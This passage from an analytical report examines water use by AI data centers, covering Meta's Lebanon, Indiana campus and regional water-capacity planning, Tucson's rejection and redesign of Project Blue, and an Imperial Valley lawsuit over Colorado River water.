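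Ordinary servers, storage and network equipment don't benefit from warmer liquid, and the water needed to cool them depends on the local climate. Microsoft's outside-air design needs water for less than 5% of the year in Wisconsin. Similar systems in hotter places may need it for up to 40% of the year, according to Han and colleagues, who cite Microsoft's fact sheet for Arizona.

OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, is a harder test of closed-loop cooling than Fairwater. Crusoe, its developer, describes the cooling as a closed loop that evaporates no water. Summer afternoons in Abilene are commonly around 35°C and sometimes pass 40°C. With coolant at 40°C, dry coolers could barely provide enough cooling on a normal July afternoon, and the chillers would have to run in a heatwave. With coolant at 45°C, the chillers would be needed only on the hottest days. On a 42°C afternoon, the air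 would be only three degrees cooler than that coolant, so the operator would have to find power for the chillers or slow the computers down.

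## Lebanon, Indiana: a data center waiting for water capacity

Meta broke ground in February 2026 on an AI campus costing more than $10 billion in Lebanon, a city about 25 miles (40 km) northwest of Indianapolis, according to the State of Indiana's *Gov. Braun Breaks Ground on $10B Meta Data Center Campus* (2026). The campus will have a capacity of 1 GW. Meta (2026) promises a closed-loop, liquid-cooled system that will use "zero water for a majority of the year". The company plans to use water during hot weather.

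For the rest of the year, the campus has reserved up to 8 MGD (30 million liters per day) for its peak day under a November 2025 agreement with the city. The agreement names the customer as Orla, LLC. Han and colleagues treat Orla's project and Meta's campus as the same data center, though they don't name Meta in their text. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop*, do name Meta, but the two papers share an author, so they aren't fully independent. The identification still seems safe, because *Indiana Advances $560M Water Supply Plan for Mega Projects Despite Objections*, in the construction magazine ENR, also lists Meta among the main users of the new water supply.

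Microsoft's campus in Mount Pleasant would also reach about 1 GW if its next two phases match the first, and its projected peak water use is 0.7 MGD (2.7 million liters per day). Meta has reserved 8 MGD, more than eleven times as much, for a campus of about the same size. Both companies describe their cooling as closed-loop, but Microsoft limits evaporation to fewer than a tenth of its servers. At the rate in the earlier 100 MW example, Meta's 8 MGD could remove 640 MW of heat by evaporation, so Meta either plans to use evaporation for much of the campus on hot days or wants to keep that option.

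### A city with no water left to promise

Meta's site is in the LEAP (Limitless Exploration/Advanced Pace) district, an industrial park of about 9,500 acres (3,800 hectares) that the state is developing along Interstate 65. Lebanon was an awkward place for the park because the city straddles two watersheds and relies on wells. Its mayor, Matt Gentry, says in The Bond Buyer's *Bonds in the works to bring water to Indiana industrial development* that the city can pump at most about 4.6 million gallons (17 million liters) per day. Meta's allocation alone is 1.7 times that amount.

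The city ran out of spare water capacity before Meta arrived. The drugmaker Eli Lilly had reserved 800,000 gallons (3.0 million liters) a day for the first phase of its factory in the district. In June 2024 Gentry announced that Lebanon could not support more commercial or housing development until it found more water, and most projects stalled, according to IBJ, an Indianapolis business newspaper. The Daily Journal's *Citizens Energy, Lebanon to tap drinking water fund* describes this as a moratorium on new homes and other development.

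Lilly had reserved the water but was not yet using it. Utilities subtract reserved water when they calculate how much they can offer other customers. Lebanon Utilities' *Preliminary Engineering Report Wholesale Water Supply* (2024) bases the city's remaining capacity on both current demand and the water allocated to future projects.

### How a utility decides whether it can serve a customer

The method is much the same everywhere, although the rules differ from state to state.

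1. The utility starts with its design capacity, the most water the system can treat and deliver in a day.
2. It subtracts what existing customers use on the peak day.
3. It subtracts capacity it has promised to customers who have not connected yet, or who do not yet use their full share.
4. It holds back a safety margin for fires, droughts and equipment failures.
5. It repeats the calculation for each part of the system, from the source to the sewage plant. The part with the least to spare sets the limit.

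An imaginary utility has a 10 MGD (38 million liters per day) treatment plant. Its customers use 4 MGD (15 million liters per day) on an average day and 6 MGD (23 million liters per day) on the peak day. The utility has promised another 2 MGD (7.6 million liters per day) and keeps 1 MGD (3.8 million liters per day) in reserve. That leaves 1 MGD of treatment capacity on the peak day for a data center with cooling towers. Other parts of the water system have their own limits.

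| Component | Spare capacity | Cooling-tower withdrawal it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Water source | 1.5 MGD (5.7 million liters per day) | 1.5 MGD (5.7 million liters per day) |
| Treatment plant | 1.0 MGD (3.8 million liters per day) | 1.0 MGD (3.8 million liters per day) |
| Water main to the site | 0.7 MGD (2.6 million liters per day) | 0.7 MGD (2.6 million liters per day) |
| Sewage plant | 0.2 MGD (0.76 million liters per day) | 0.8 MGD (3.0 million liters per day) |

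The sewage plant can support a withdrawal larger than its spare capacity because a cooling tower running at four cycles of concentration sends only a quarter of the water it withdraws to the sewer. The water main can support the least additional demand, so it limits what the utility can offer to 0.7 MGD, enough to cool a 56 MW data center by evaporation. On an average day, 6 MGD of the treatment plant's capacity is unused.

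Han and colleagues use California as their example. Utilities there begin planning an expansion when demand reaches 80 to 90% of design capacity. Regulators can forbid new connections once a utility has committed all its approved capacity, even if actual demand is at 70% or less. California also generally limits state loans for expansion to about 10% above existing peak-day demand. That limit suits a slowly growing town, but under such a rule, state loans would have covered less than 0.5 MGD (1.9 million liters per day) of extra capacity for Lebanon.

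Any component of a water system can limit how much it supplies. In Leesburg, Virginia, the system as a whole had enough capacity, but a technology company still agreed to pay $25 million for water and sewer improvements to secure about 0.64 MGD (2.4 million liters per day). In Botetourt County, also in Virginia, the limit is the source. Raising a planned Google data center's supply from 2 to 8 MGD (7.6 to 30 million liters per day) would require new sources of water, and it can take 20 years to find one and bring it into service. A larger reservoir solves only a shortage at the source because, as Akinade and colleagues point out, extra storage does not increase the amount of water that a treatment plant and its pipes can deliver in a day.

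### How much do utilities have to spare?

The US Environmental Protection Agency's most recent national survey of spare treatment capacity dates from 2006. The table below gives its averages, as compiled by Han and colleagues. The last column shows how much data center heat that capacity could remove through evaporation, at the rate in the 100 MW example.

| People served | Average spare capacity | Heat that evaporation could remove |
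|---|---|---|
| 100 or fewer | 0.08 MGD (0.30 million liters per day) | 6 MW |
| 101–500 | 0.14 MGD (0.53 million liters per day) | 11 MW |
| 501–3,300 | 0.34 MGD (1.3 million liters per day) | 27 MW |
| 3,301–10,000 | 0.68 MGD (2.6 million liters per day) | 54 MW |
| 10,001–50,000 | 0.84 MGD (3.2 million liters per day) | 67 MW |
| 50,001–100,000 | 2.48 MGD (9.4 million liters per day) | 198 MW |
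| 100,001–500,000 | 3.86 MGD (15 million liters per day) | 309 MW |
| Over 500,000 | 9.41 MGD (36 million liters per day) | 753 MW |

By these figures, the average big-city utility does not have enough spare capacity to cool a 1 GW campus by evaporation alone. The amount a utility could offer would be even smaller, because the survey subtracts only peak-day flow from design capacity. It does not account for water promised to future customers, safety margins or the limits of pipes and sewers.

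But the figures are twenty years old. Han and colleagues argue that the situation is probably similar or worse today, because utilities usually expand only as fast as their populations grow. This is a plausible guess, but utilities whose customers now use less water per person may have more to spare. In 2025, more than half of California's urban water suppliers reported no annual surplus. California is drier than most states, though, and annual surplus doesn't measure spare capacity on the peak day.

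Even a large utility can run short if it serves enough data centers. Loudoun Water, in Northern Virginia, had less than 30 MGD (114 million liters per day) to spare in 2022. Han and colleagues estimate that its data centers would need 20 to 50 MGD (76 to 189 million liters per day) of capacity if they all used evaporative cooling. Most use dry cooling, and their measured peak withdrawal in 2024 was 10.9 MGD (41 million liters per day). Han and colleagues suspect that the utility's limits were part of the reason for choosing dry cooling. If so, some of the low water use that companies report is due to a shortage of water capacity, which led operators to use more electricity for cooling.

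### Bringing 25 MGD to Lebanon

Lebanon's solution is to buy treated water from Citizens Energy Group, the Indianapolis utility. Citizens is expanding two treatment plants and laying about 52 miles (84 km) of water mains, for which it needs some 475 easements from landowners. Lebanon Utilities' *Wholesale Water Frequently Asked Questions* gives the start dates:

- January 2027: up to 2 MGD (7.6 million liters per day)
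- January 2028: up to 10 MGD (38 million liters per day) in total
- January 2031: up to 25 MGD (95 million liters per day) in total

These are maximum flows rather than averages, as a Citizens manager told the public radio station WFYI.

The Indianapolis Recorder reports that construction should take about six years and that the state first approached Citizens about the district's water in March 2022. The time from that first approach to full delivery is nearly nine years.

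The whole program will cost more than $1.1 billion: $560 million for the new supply, $225 million for upgrades to Lebanon's existing water system, and $350 million for a larger sewage plant. Sewage treatment is a separate constraint. The current plant can treat 5 MGD (19 million liters per day) on average and 15 MGD (57 million liters per day) at its peak, according to Lebanon Utilities' *Lebanon WWTP Expansion & Clean Water Improvements*. The city expects to need 20 MGD (76 million liters per day) on average and 48.3 MGD (183 million liters per day) at peak.

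State loans finance the new supply. Citizens says that its customers will not pay for the supply and that it is not responsible for repaying the loans. Lebanon Utilities says that sewer rates inside the LEAP district will repay them and that the project will not raise its current customers' rates. The State of Indiana (2026) was less definite in its July review of one part of the work, a $71.7 million package of tanks, pumps and pipe in Lebanon. It wrote that monthly user rates "may need to be analyzed" to see whether the loan requires adjustments. If the district attracts fewer tenants than the state hopes, someone else will have to cover the shortfall, most likely the state.

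Meta will pay the full cost of its own water and sewer service, plus more than $120 million for water infrastructure and other public works, according to CommercialSearch's *Meta Breaks Ground on $10B Indiana Data Center*. Han and colleagues estimate that serving the campus requires an investment of about $270 million, the sum of 32% of the cost of the new water supply and 27% of the cost of the sewage expansion. The 32% is sound because it compares Meta's 8 MGD peak with the supply's 25 MGD maximum. The 27% looks too high because they divide Meta's peak sewage allocation of 4 MGD (15 million liters per day) by the planned increase in the plant's average capacity. Comparing peak with peak, or average with average, gives 12 or 13%, which would lower the total to about $225 million. Meta's upfront payment covers only part of either estimate, and the rest would have to come from the rates Meta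 pays or from other customers.

Local opposition could still delay the schedule. The project needs a $48 million booster station with two 1.5-million-gallon (5.7-million-liter) tanks. Neighbors objected to an earlier site in a Whitestown subdivision, so Citizens proposed one in rural Hendricks County, where residents are objecting too. *Fight over water for LEAP spreads to Hendricks County* (McCoy, 2026) reports that county commissioners criticized the plan but seemed unsure whether they had the authority to stop it. In Indianapolis, 21 of the 24 members of the city-county council signed a letter of concern about the wider project, according to ENR. Residents there dislike the plan to return treated wastewater from the district to Eagle Creek Reservoir, which lies in a popular park.

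### Peaking factors, measured and inferred

Meta's agreement gives an average demand of 4 MGD (15 million liters per day), which would make its peaking factor (peak-day use divided by average-day use) only 2. Han and colleagues doubt this and estimate the average from Meta's existing US data centers, which withdraw about 0.20 liters per kilowatt-hour of computing. At that rate, a campus with 1 GW of computing would withdraw 1.27 MGD (4.8 million liters per day) on average, making the peaking factor 6.3 (8 MGD divided by 1.27 MGD). They call 6.3 a minimum because the new campus should use less water per kilowatt-hour than Meta's older ones and not all of the 1 GW will go to computing.

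They are probably right about the average. At 4 MGD, the campus would withdraw 0.63 liters per kilowatt-hour, three times Meta's current rate, which is hard to reconcile with using no water for most of the year. The 8 MGD peak is less certain, since developers have reason to reserve more than they expect to need. Han and colleagues reply that reserving capacity is expensive, so the figure should be close to real demand. But a machine-written summary of a city podcast by Citizen Portal describes preliminary reservations in Lebanon that require only a 10% refundable deposit. Meta's agreement is final and may be stricter. Still, the factor of 6.3 is a reserved peak divided by an estimated average, and it could be lower in actual operation.

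Measurements from working data centers are scarce. For cooling towers, Han and colleagues get a ratio of peak-day to average-day water use of about 2.2 in two places. The ratio for The Dalles, Oregon, was measured on a section of the city's pipe network where a Google data center uses most of the water. The other customers there probably have steadier demand, so Google's own ratio may be higher. In Phoenix, a data center's water use per kilowatt-hour in its highest month was 1.46 times the average. Multiplying by 1.5, a standard minimum for converting monthly peaks to daily ones, gives 2.19. The Phoenix summer readings are implausibly high, but an error that inflated every month equally would not change the ratio.

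Hybrid cooling, which Han and colleagues call dry cooling with evaporative assistance, has much higher factors. The earlier estimate for Microsoft's campus in West Des Moines, Iowa, was at least 6.45 before rounding. That is the campus's water use in its highest month, 4.30 times the average, multiplied by the same 1.5. The metered water includes water for sinks and toilets, which people use all year, so the factor for cooling alone must be higher. A study of utility data measured a factor of 10 for data centers as a group in Prince William County, Virginia, in 2024.

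The reason is the one in the earlier comparison of two 100 MW sites: hybrid cooling saves water on mild days but not on the hottest. If a site withdraws water at its full rate on some fraction of days and none on the others, its peaking factor is 1 divided by that fraction:

- 50% of days: 2
- 15% of days: 6.7
- 5% of days: 20

Using water on 5% of days instead of 15% cuts annual use by two thirds and triples the factor. Cooling towers have lower factors because they use water nearly all year.

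Most other tenants in LEAP have steadier demand. Factors calculated from their agreements with the city range from 1.06 for one of Lilly's projects to 3.0 for a hospital.

### What the wait could cost Meta

Han and colleagues write that the campus may not be able to run at full capacity until it gets its 8 million gallons of water per day in 2031. That is possible, but the campus would probably lose little computing.

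A peaking factor of 6.3 corresponds to using water at the full rate on about 16% of days. If none of the water arrived and the campus could run only half its computers on those days, it would lose about 8% of a year's computing. Meta could reduce that loss by installing more chillers, if it could get the power to run them in a heatwave.

Much of the water may also come sooner. Lebanon should have up to 10 MGD of new supply from January 2028. Han and colleagues found agreements that reserve about 2.9 MGD (11 million liters per day) for five other projects in the district. If no one else had a claim, that would leave 7.1 MGD (27 million liters per day) for Meta, nearly its full allocation. Others will want some of it, because the city has been turning developers away since 2024. But Meta won't need all 8 MGD until it finishes building the campus. The shortage is therefore likely to affect hot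 days in at most three summers, from 2028 to 2030, unless opposition delays the pipes.

### Three other places that ran short

Lebanon could buy water from a big neighboring utility with state loans. Other places have had fewer options.

In Newton County, Georgia, a data center project requested about 6 MGD (23 million liters per day) in 2025, more than the county's system could supply. "We just don't have the water," a representative of the county's water authority told The New York Times. Han and colleagues report that, according to the county's planning documents, a new reservoir and treatment plant would cost about $12 million per MGD, so 6 MGD would cost around $72 million before pipelines and sewage treatment. Without outside money, local customers will pay for the expansion that industry and future growth require, and their rates would rise 33% over two years, compared with the usual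 2% or so a year.

In The Dalles, Oregon, the problem is instead getting federal approval to store more water. Akinade and colleagues calculate that the flow of the Columbia River at the city could in theory support more than 9,000 GW of computing even in a drought, about seven times the generating capacity of the whole United States. But the city's reservoir is on federal land in the Mount Hood forest, and enlarging it would require a federal environmental review and approval. To speed this up, the city is considering legislation that would transfer the land. Google has already paid for a water storage project in the city, but the larger reservoir has yet to be paid for, and paying for it would not remove the need for federal approval.

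In Port Washington, Wisconsin, Vantage's request for 1.2 MGD (4.5 million liters per day) would have taken at least 60% of the town's spare capacity. Vantage is paying for more than $100 million of water infrastructure, or over $80 million for each MGD it requested. That is more than twice the upper end of the $10 to 40 million range that Han and colleagues consider normal. The project probably includes pipes or storage that will also serve other customers, in which case Vantage is paying to expand the town's water system.

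## Tucson, Arizona: a city's refusal and a change of cooling design

Project Blue is a data center campus that the developer Beale Infrastructure is building on 290 acres (117 hectares) of desert just outside Tucson, Arizona. In August 2025 the city refused to supply it with water. Six weeks later Beale announced a new cooling design that would not evaporate water.

Beale has never named its original tenant, but the Arizona Daily Star reported that county memos from 2023 identify it as Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business. In June 2025 Pima County's supervisors approved the rezoning and agreed to sell Beale the land. The site lay outside the city limits, and Tucson Water, the city's utility, would serve it only if the city annexed the site.

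### The plan that Tucson turned down

Beale planned to cool the campus with reclaimed water, which is treated wastewater supplied for uses other than drinking. It offered to spend $100 million on an 18-mile (29 km) pipeline and a 30-acre (12-hectare) basin for returning water to the aquifer, and then give both to Tucson Water. The City of Tucson's July fact sheet, *Project Blue* (2025), lists the planned power and water use for this site and for a second one that Beale was considering inside the city.

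| Planned in July 2025 | Main site, first phase | Main site, complete | Second site, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power capacity | 250–350 MW | 400–600 MW | 500–700 MW |
| Annual withdrawal, reclaimed water | 143 million gallons (543 million liters) | 283 million gallons (1.07 billion liters) | 339 million gallons (1.28 billion liters) |
| Average-day withdrawal | 0.39 MGD (1.5 million liters per day) | 0.78 MGD (2.9 million liters per day) | 0.93 MGD (3.5 million liters per day) |

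These volumes are low for a campus with cooling towers. The first phase has a contract for up to 286 MW of electricity. At the rate in the earlier 100 MW example, towers removing that much heat would withdraw 3.6 MGD (14 million liters per day) year-round, nine times the planned average. So the original design probably called for evaporating water only in hot weather. Its peak-day withdrawal could have been several times the average, but the fact sheet has no peak-day figure.

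Tucson had enough reclaimed water for both sites. Together they would have withdrawn 6% of the roughly 10.4 billion gallons (39 billion liters) a year that the city expected to have available from 2026. Its customers were using less than half of that supply, and some of the unused water refills the aquifer. But the first phase would have used drinking water for cooling until the reclaimed-water pipeline was ready, for up to two years after opening.

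Hundreds of people came to a public meeting in July 2025, many of them hostile. According to the Tucson Sentinel's *Project Blue hammered over water & power use* (2025), one speaker asked the city manager, Tim Thomure, how the city would enforce the two-year limit. Critics also questioned how it would enforce Beale's promise to be "water positive" by replacing more water than the campus consumed. Others feared higher electricity bills, or objected to the non-disclosure agreements that kept details from the public. County officials had promised to keep Amazon's identity secret for up to five years.

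On August 6 the city council voted unanimously to end the negotiations and cancel the annexation hearing. The City of Tucson's *Motions Adopted Under Aug. 6, 2025, Study Session Item 8/Project Blue* (2025) states that the council would not approve the project "as it has been proposed".

By refusing, the city gave up tax revenue, which the fact sheet projected at $97 million over ten years from the first phase. Beale also canceled the pipeline, which could have replaced up to 100 million gallons (377 million liters) a year of drinking water at the city's Los Reales Sustainability Campus. That maximum is 70% of the annual withdrawal planned for the first phase.

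### What the city could not withhold

Without annexation, Beale could not get water from Tucson Water, but the vote did not undo the county's approval of the land. The sale contract made annexation a condition, so many observers thought the vote had ended the deal. According to This Is Tucson, Beale replied that the condition protected the buyer, so only Beale could waive it.

Lee Ziesche of the No Desert Data Center Coalition, the main opposition group, argued that the county could still refuse to close the sale. Matt Heinz, a supervisor who supported the project, thought refusing would almost certainly end in court (Axios, *Controversial Project Blue data center nears final OK from Pima County*, 2025). The sale went through, and by March 2026 the county was deciding how to spend the $20.8 million it had made (Schutte, *Pima County Directs $20.8 Million in Project Blue Land Sale Proceeds*,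 2026).

The city had no say over electricity either. Tucson Electric Power (TEP) has to serve every customer in its territory, and the state's Arizona Corporation Commission regulates it. TEP filed its agreement with Beale's affiliate 19 days after the council's vote, and the commission approved it 4–1 in December 2025. According to the commission's *ACC approves TEP energy supply agreement* (2025), the contract runs for ten years, with minimum monthly bills and a gradual increase in load over 18 months, and the developer pays for any infrastructure that serves only the campus.

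Rejecting the contract might not have stopped the project. Commissioner Lea Márquez Peterson pointed out that TEP's standard rates for large customers would then have applied, without the contract's extra protections. The one dissenter, Rachel Walden, supported data centers in general but wanted a longer contract and stiffer penalties for leaving early.

The campus still needed water for drinking and fighting fires, and Gammage & Burnham (2026), an Arizona law firm, explains how it could get it. A 1980 state law restricts new groundwater pumping around Tucson but preserves older rights. Owners can sell some of these rights separately from the land, and the buyer can pump from a new well in the same management area if the state approves. A company tied to Beale used three such rights to get permits for two wells. The state's Department of Water Resources had to check that the rights were valid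 and the wells met its rules, but it had no power to judge whether the project was a good idea. Arizona's requirement to prove a 100-year water supply did not apply because it covers housing subdivisions.

The permits allow the wells to withdraw 31.4 million gallons (119 million liters) a year. That is about a fifth of what the first phase would have withdrawn for cooling under the original plan, so these rights could not have replaced the city's water without a change of design. Beale might have found more water elsewhere. A state official told AZ Luminaria (*Project Blue data center pushes ahead in Pima County*, 2025) that the options also included another water provider or credits for water stored underground. Either would have taken time and probably started another fight.

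### The redesign

Beale Infrastructure (2025) announced on September 17 that it would use "air cooling technology that utilizes a closed-loop system" and consume no water for industrial cooling. Together these statements describe dry cooling, although, as at Mount Pleasant, "closed-loop" alone would not be enough to show that. The county made the design part of a binding agreement in December. The agreement limits water consumption to domestic needs such as bathrooms and kitchens, according to AZ Luminaria's *Pima County supervisors approve agreement outlining Beale's commitments on Project Blue* (2025).

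| First phase | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Main source of water | Reclaimed water, after up to two years of drinking water | Groundwater from two wells |
| Annual on-site withdrawal | 143 million gallons (543 million liters), for cooling | 5.5–7.3 million gallons (21–28 million liters), for domestic use |
| Average-day withdrawal | 390,000 gallons (1.5 million liters) | 15,000–20,000 gallons (57,000–76,000 liters) |
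| Maximum electricity supply | 286 MW | 286 MW |
| Reclaimed-water works | $100 million | None |
| Stated investment | $3.6 billion | $3.6 billion |

Annual water withdrawal falls by about 95%. Beale also needs 1 to 3 million gallons (3.8 to 11 million liters) to fill the cooling loop, and equipment makers recommend replacing that water every five to ten years, according to the Arizona Daily Star. Filling and refilling the loop adds little to the annual average.

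The wells' pumps will be much larger than these volumes suggest. Each can deliver 600 gallons (2,300 liters) a minute, which KGUN 9's *Well permits disclose how Project Blue will get its water* compares with the flow that fire sprinklers need. Sharon Megdal, a water expert at the University of Arizona, told the station that the campus would probably use much less than its permits allow, but that she would have preferred it to join a large water system that plans for the whole region. Because of the refusal, a campus that would eventually have run mostly on treated wastewater will instead pump groundwater, though far less of it.

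The records don't allow a proper comparison of construction costs. Beale saves the $100 million for the pipeline but has to buy different cooling equipment. The $3.6 billion is an estimate made for an economic impact study, and it stayed the same when the design changed.

Beale told the county in a letter that with the new design, "less energy is made available for computing, as more energy is reallocated towards cooling." Han and colleagues assume that evaporation lowers PUE by 0.15 at the peak, which gives a rough idea of how much computing power is lost. With 286 MW for the whole site, a hot-day PUE of 1.20 with evaporation would leave 238 MW for computing, while a PUE of 1.35 without it would leave 212 MW, or 11% less. The loss over a full year would be smaller if the operator installed the extra computers anyway and slowed them down on hot afternoons. Chips that accept warmer coolant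 would also reduce it.

### Did the burden move to the grid?

Opponents answered that dry cooling only replaces one problem with another. The Watershed Management Group's *Protect Our Water Future, What You Can Do About Project Blue* (2025) argued in August that air cooling needs much more power. Beale replied that it was asking TEP for no more electricity than before, for the first phase or the full campus, and that the first phase would need no new power plants.

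Beale is right about the maximum demand. The limit stayed at 286 MW, so the redesign doesn't require TEP to add capacity. Dry cooling instead reduces the computing the site can do by a tenth. But each unit of computing now takes more electricity, and if the tenant builds the lost tenth elsewhere, another grid will have to power it.

The promise of "no new power plants" is also more limited than it seems. TEP does not plan to add generation for the first phase beyond what was already in its 2023 resource plan, according to the Arizona Corporation Commission's *Vice Chair Myers pushes back on data center Green New Deal commitment* (2025). The campus will still use some of that planned supply, which other new customers might have used. The contract covers only the first of three phases, and each later phase needs a new contract.

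Dry cooling probably saves water overall, even before allowing for the fixed limit on the site's power. It uses more electricity, so some of the water saved on site might evaporate at power plants instead if the operator kept the same amount of computing. With an electricity penalty like the one at Google's Nevada data center, a 286 MW site would use an extra 160 to 256 million kilowatt-hours a year. The original design would have consumed about 108 million gallons (407 million liters) of water a year if three quarters of its withdrawal evaporated. To cancel out that saving, power plants would have to consume 1.6 to 2.5 liters for each extra kilowatt-hour. Coal plants with cooling towers can consume that much, but modern gas plants typically consume less than half as much and solar panels almost none. TEP plans to stop burning coal by 2032.

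Beale said it was committing to match all the electricity it used with renewable energy, but its agreement with the county requires only "commercially reasonable efforts", with an annual check by an outside verifier. Matching over a year also does not guarantee renewable power on a hot evening, when the chillers are running after sunset.

### What the refusal did to the project

Amazon appears to have left because of the redesign. Three unnamed sources gave the Arizona Daily Star that reason, and one said Amazon "can't live with air cooling". Beale would neither confirm nor deny it. The explanation fits Amazon's preference for evaporative cooling on hot days in Louisiana, though Amazon may also have had other reasons for leaving such an unpopular project. The same sources said Beale was negotiating with Meta.

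The refusal also caused trouble during construction, when crews need water to keep down dust. In spring 2026 the city discovered that a contractor had obtained a temporary meter from Tucson Water and was trucking city water to the site, and it revoked the meter. The county then cited the contractor for dust violations, which the contractor blamed on the loss of the meter. Beale paused site work while it looked for another source of water. Cree (2026), in *Tucson business halts water sales to Project Blue contractor*, reported that a local recycling business stopped selling water to the construction crews in July after a public backlash.

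Work continued despite these problems. Kunichoff (2026) reports in *Project Blue aims for 2028 finish as data center proposals multiply* that contractors have drilled the wells and that Beale says the first phase could be complete by the end of 2028. Beale had earlier hoped to start operating in 2027, so the project may be about a year late, but there may not be much of a delay, because the July 2025 fact sheet already had construction continuing into 2028 and a campus can open before it is complete. Any delay is hard to blame on the redesign, because Beale was still giving 2027 as its target in December 2025, after the design had changed.

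Losing the city's water changed Project Blue's design, reduced its computing by perhaps a tenth on hot days and probably caused it to lose a tenant. The loss of the plans for a second site may have mattered more, since that site depended on the same pipeline, but Beale had not yet settled on a location. Tucson's influence was limited because Beale already had the county's approval and could get electricity without the city. A developer who still needed either one would have been in a weaker position.

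### Tucson's rules for large water users

The council adopted new rules on August 19, 2025, less than two weeks after the vote. Under the City of Tucson's *Ordinance No. 12188* (2025), a new customer that expects to use at least 7.48 million gallons (28 million liters) a month, averaged over the year, must apply to the council for water. This threshold equals about 90 million gallons (340 million liters) of withdrawal a year. The rules also cover existing customers who want a larger meter if they already use that much or would with the new meter.

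Applicants must estimate their annual, monthly and daily water demand and submit a conservation plan. City staff check, among other things, that the customer will use water as efficiently as practicable, that the city has enough water and that the economic benefit justifies the use. Reclaimed water should normally make up at least 30% of the total, although the utility's director can set a different share. Applications are public records, which partly addresses the complaint about secrecy.

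The council can approve an application, deny it, or send it back for more information. An approved plan becomes a binding contract, and the customer may not exceed the approved annual volume by more than 20%. Fines can initially reach twice the monthly charge for the water used in violation, and 20 times that charge for repeated or lasting violations. The utility can also restrict the flow or suspend service.

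The rules cover new connections to Tucson Water, including those outside the city limits, but they don't apply to a site with its own wells. They would not have applied to the redesigned Project Blue even if it were a city customer, because its expected withdrawal is about 8% of the threshold. The original first phase would have exceeded the threshold by 60%.

A threshold based on average use can also miss a data center with high peak demand. The hybrid-cooled 100 MW site in the earlier example withdraws 46 million gallons (173 million liters) a year. A site of the same design almost twice as large could stay below Tucson's threshold and still withdraw nearly 2.5 million gallons (9.3 million liters) a day in a heatwave.

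Thomure has said that the city acted quickly to "plant our flag" and expected to revise the rules. Casanova (2026) reported in *Tucson is set to approve changes for large water users* that the council had scheduled a public hearing on amendments for September 22, 2026, but that critics thought the changes too weak. The Watershed Management Group wants large users to replace all the water they consume. It also wants to cut the threshold by three quarters, so that the rules would apply to hybrid sites like the one in the example of about 50 MW or more.

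## Imperial Valley, California: a lawsuit over Colorado River water

When Tucson refused to supply water to Project Blue, the developer gave up evaporative cooling. A developer in California's Imperial Valley was also refused water in 2026, but sued to get it.

Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing, led by the lawyer Sebastian Rucci, wants to build a 330 MW AI data center next to the small city of Imperial. At about 950,000 square feet (88,000 square meters), it would be the largest in the state, according to Western Water's *Data center water fight heads to Imperial County court* (2026). The valley is a desert full of farms, and its only fresh water comes from the Colorado River. The Imperial Irrigation District, a public agency with an elected board, delivers that water and supplies the valley's electricity.

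### How much water the company wants

Published figures for the data center's water use differ by about 10%, partly because Western water agencies measure water in acre-feet. An acre-foot is the amount of water that would cover an acre of land one foot deep, or about 326,000 gallons (1.23 million liters).

| Figure | Annual volume | Acre-feet a year |
|---|---|---|
| Company's application: 880 acre-feet a year | 287 million gallons (1.09 billion liters) | 880 |
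| Rucci's public figure: 750,000 gallons a day | 274 million gallons (1.04 billion liters) | 840 |
| News reports: 260 million gallons a year | 260 million gallons (0.98 billion liters) | 798 |
| Neighboring farm's average allotment | 262 million gallons (0.99 billion liters) | 804 |

The first three rows show on-site withdrawals for cooling. The 750,000 gallons (2.8 million liters) a day must be a rounded average, because a year at that rate comes close to the amount in the application. KPBS's *Imperial Valley data center developer files lawsuit seeking access to Colorado River* gives both 260 million gallons and 880 acre-feet, which don't match. The 260 million figure probably comes from the average allotment, 262 million gallons, of a farm that the company wants to stop irrigating. TechRadar gives 287 million gallons, the correct conversion of 880 acre-feet.

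This is a modest amount for such a hot place. At the rate in the earlier 100 MW example, cooling towers removing 330 MW of heat would withdraw 4.1 MGD (16 million liters per day), five times the average in the application. The company may plan to evaporate water only in hot weather, or expect to run well below 330 MW. A high summer peak would have been a serious problem in Lebanon, but it matters much less here because the district's share of the river averages about 2,770 MGD (10.5 billion liters per day). The district's canals already carry most of that water to farms, but the company does not have permission to take any of it.

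### From wastewater to river water

For months Rucci promised to cool the data center with reclaimed water from the cities of Imperial and El Centro. A post on his law firm's website in February 2026 claimed that the facility "does not touch a single drop of the Colorado River". The claim was overstated even then, because the cities' wastewater is river water that people have already used.

The plan had collapsed two months earlier. According to the *Verified Petition for Writ of Mandate and Declaratory Relief* that opened its lawsuit, Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing had offered to upgrade both cities' treatment plants and pay millions of dollars for the water. It would have sent the 87% it didn't need to the Salton Sea, a shrinking salt lake that collects the valley's runoff. If the other 13% was the data center's 880 acre-feet, the plants would have treated about 2.2 billion gallons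 (8.3 billion liters) a year, so there was plenty of wastewater.

The city of Imperial pulled out on November 26, 2025. Eight days later it sued to stop the county from exempting the project from environmental review. El Centro pulled out the following week and announced that it had never made an agreement with any data center developer. The company tried for four more months to revive the deal. It then applied to the district for river water on April 22, 2026, and the district refused on May 1.

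In the June primary the company backed a challenger for a seat on the district's board. The challenger lost heavily, and the company filed its suit a few days later, on June 5.

### What the district holds and whom it must serve

The district has a right to 3.1 million acre-feet of Colorado River water a year, or about 1 trillion gallons (3.8 trillion liters), which it holds in trust for its users. Under a 2020 appeals court decision, *Abatti v. Imperial Irrigation District*, landowners have "a right to service" that comes with their land, but they do not own a share of the river. The district decides how to divide the water, but it has to treat farms, cities and industry equitably. Farms get about 97% of the water.

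The district gives each field an annual allotment, and its rules allow some trading:

- A farmer can group several fields and use their combined water on any of them.
- Any user can buy spare water through a clearinghouse, first come, first served, for that calendar year.
- A user can send water to a chosen buyer only if both are in the same category, so a farm cannot send its water to a data center.

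New industrial projects need a supply agreement approved by the board. The district has set aside up to 25,000 acre-feet (8.1 billion gallons, or 31 billion liters) a year for new non-farm users, and 18,620 acre-feet (6.1 billion gallons, or 23 billion liters) of that is still available. The data center would take less than 5% of what is left.

The company calculates that, as a new user, it could owe up to $1,109.74 per acre-foot, while farms pay $20 and existing industry pays $85. It argues that the fees break a state limit on charges for public services. Even at the full rate, its first year's water would cost about $980,000, or about 3% of the $28.7 million in annual taxes it expects the project to generate, so it could easily afford the water.

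### The company's case for the farm's water

The company has leased a 160-acre (65-hectare) farm beside its 75-acre (30-hectare) site. It proposes to leave the fields fallow (unplanted) and use the water for cooling. Imperial Valley Computer Manufacturing relies mainly on two sections of California's Water Code.

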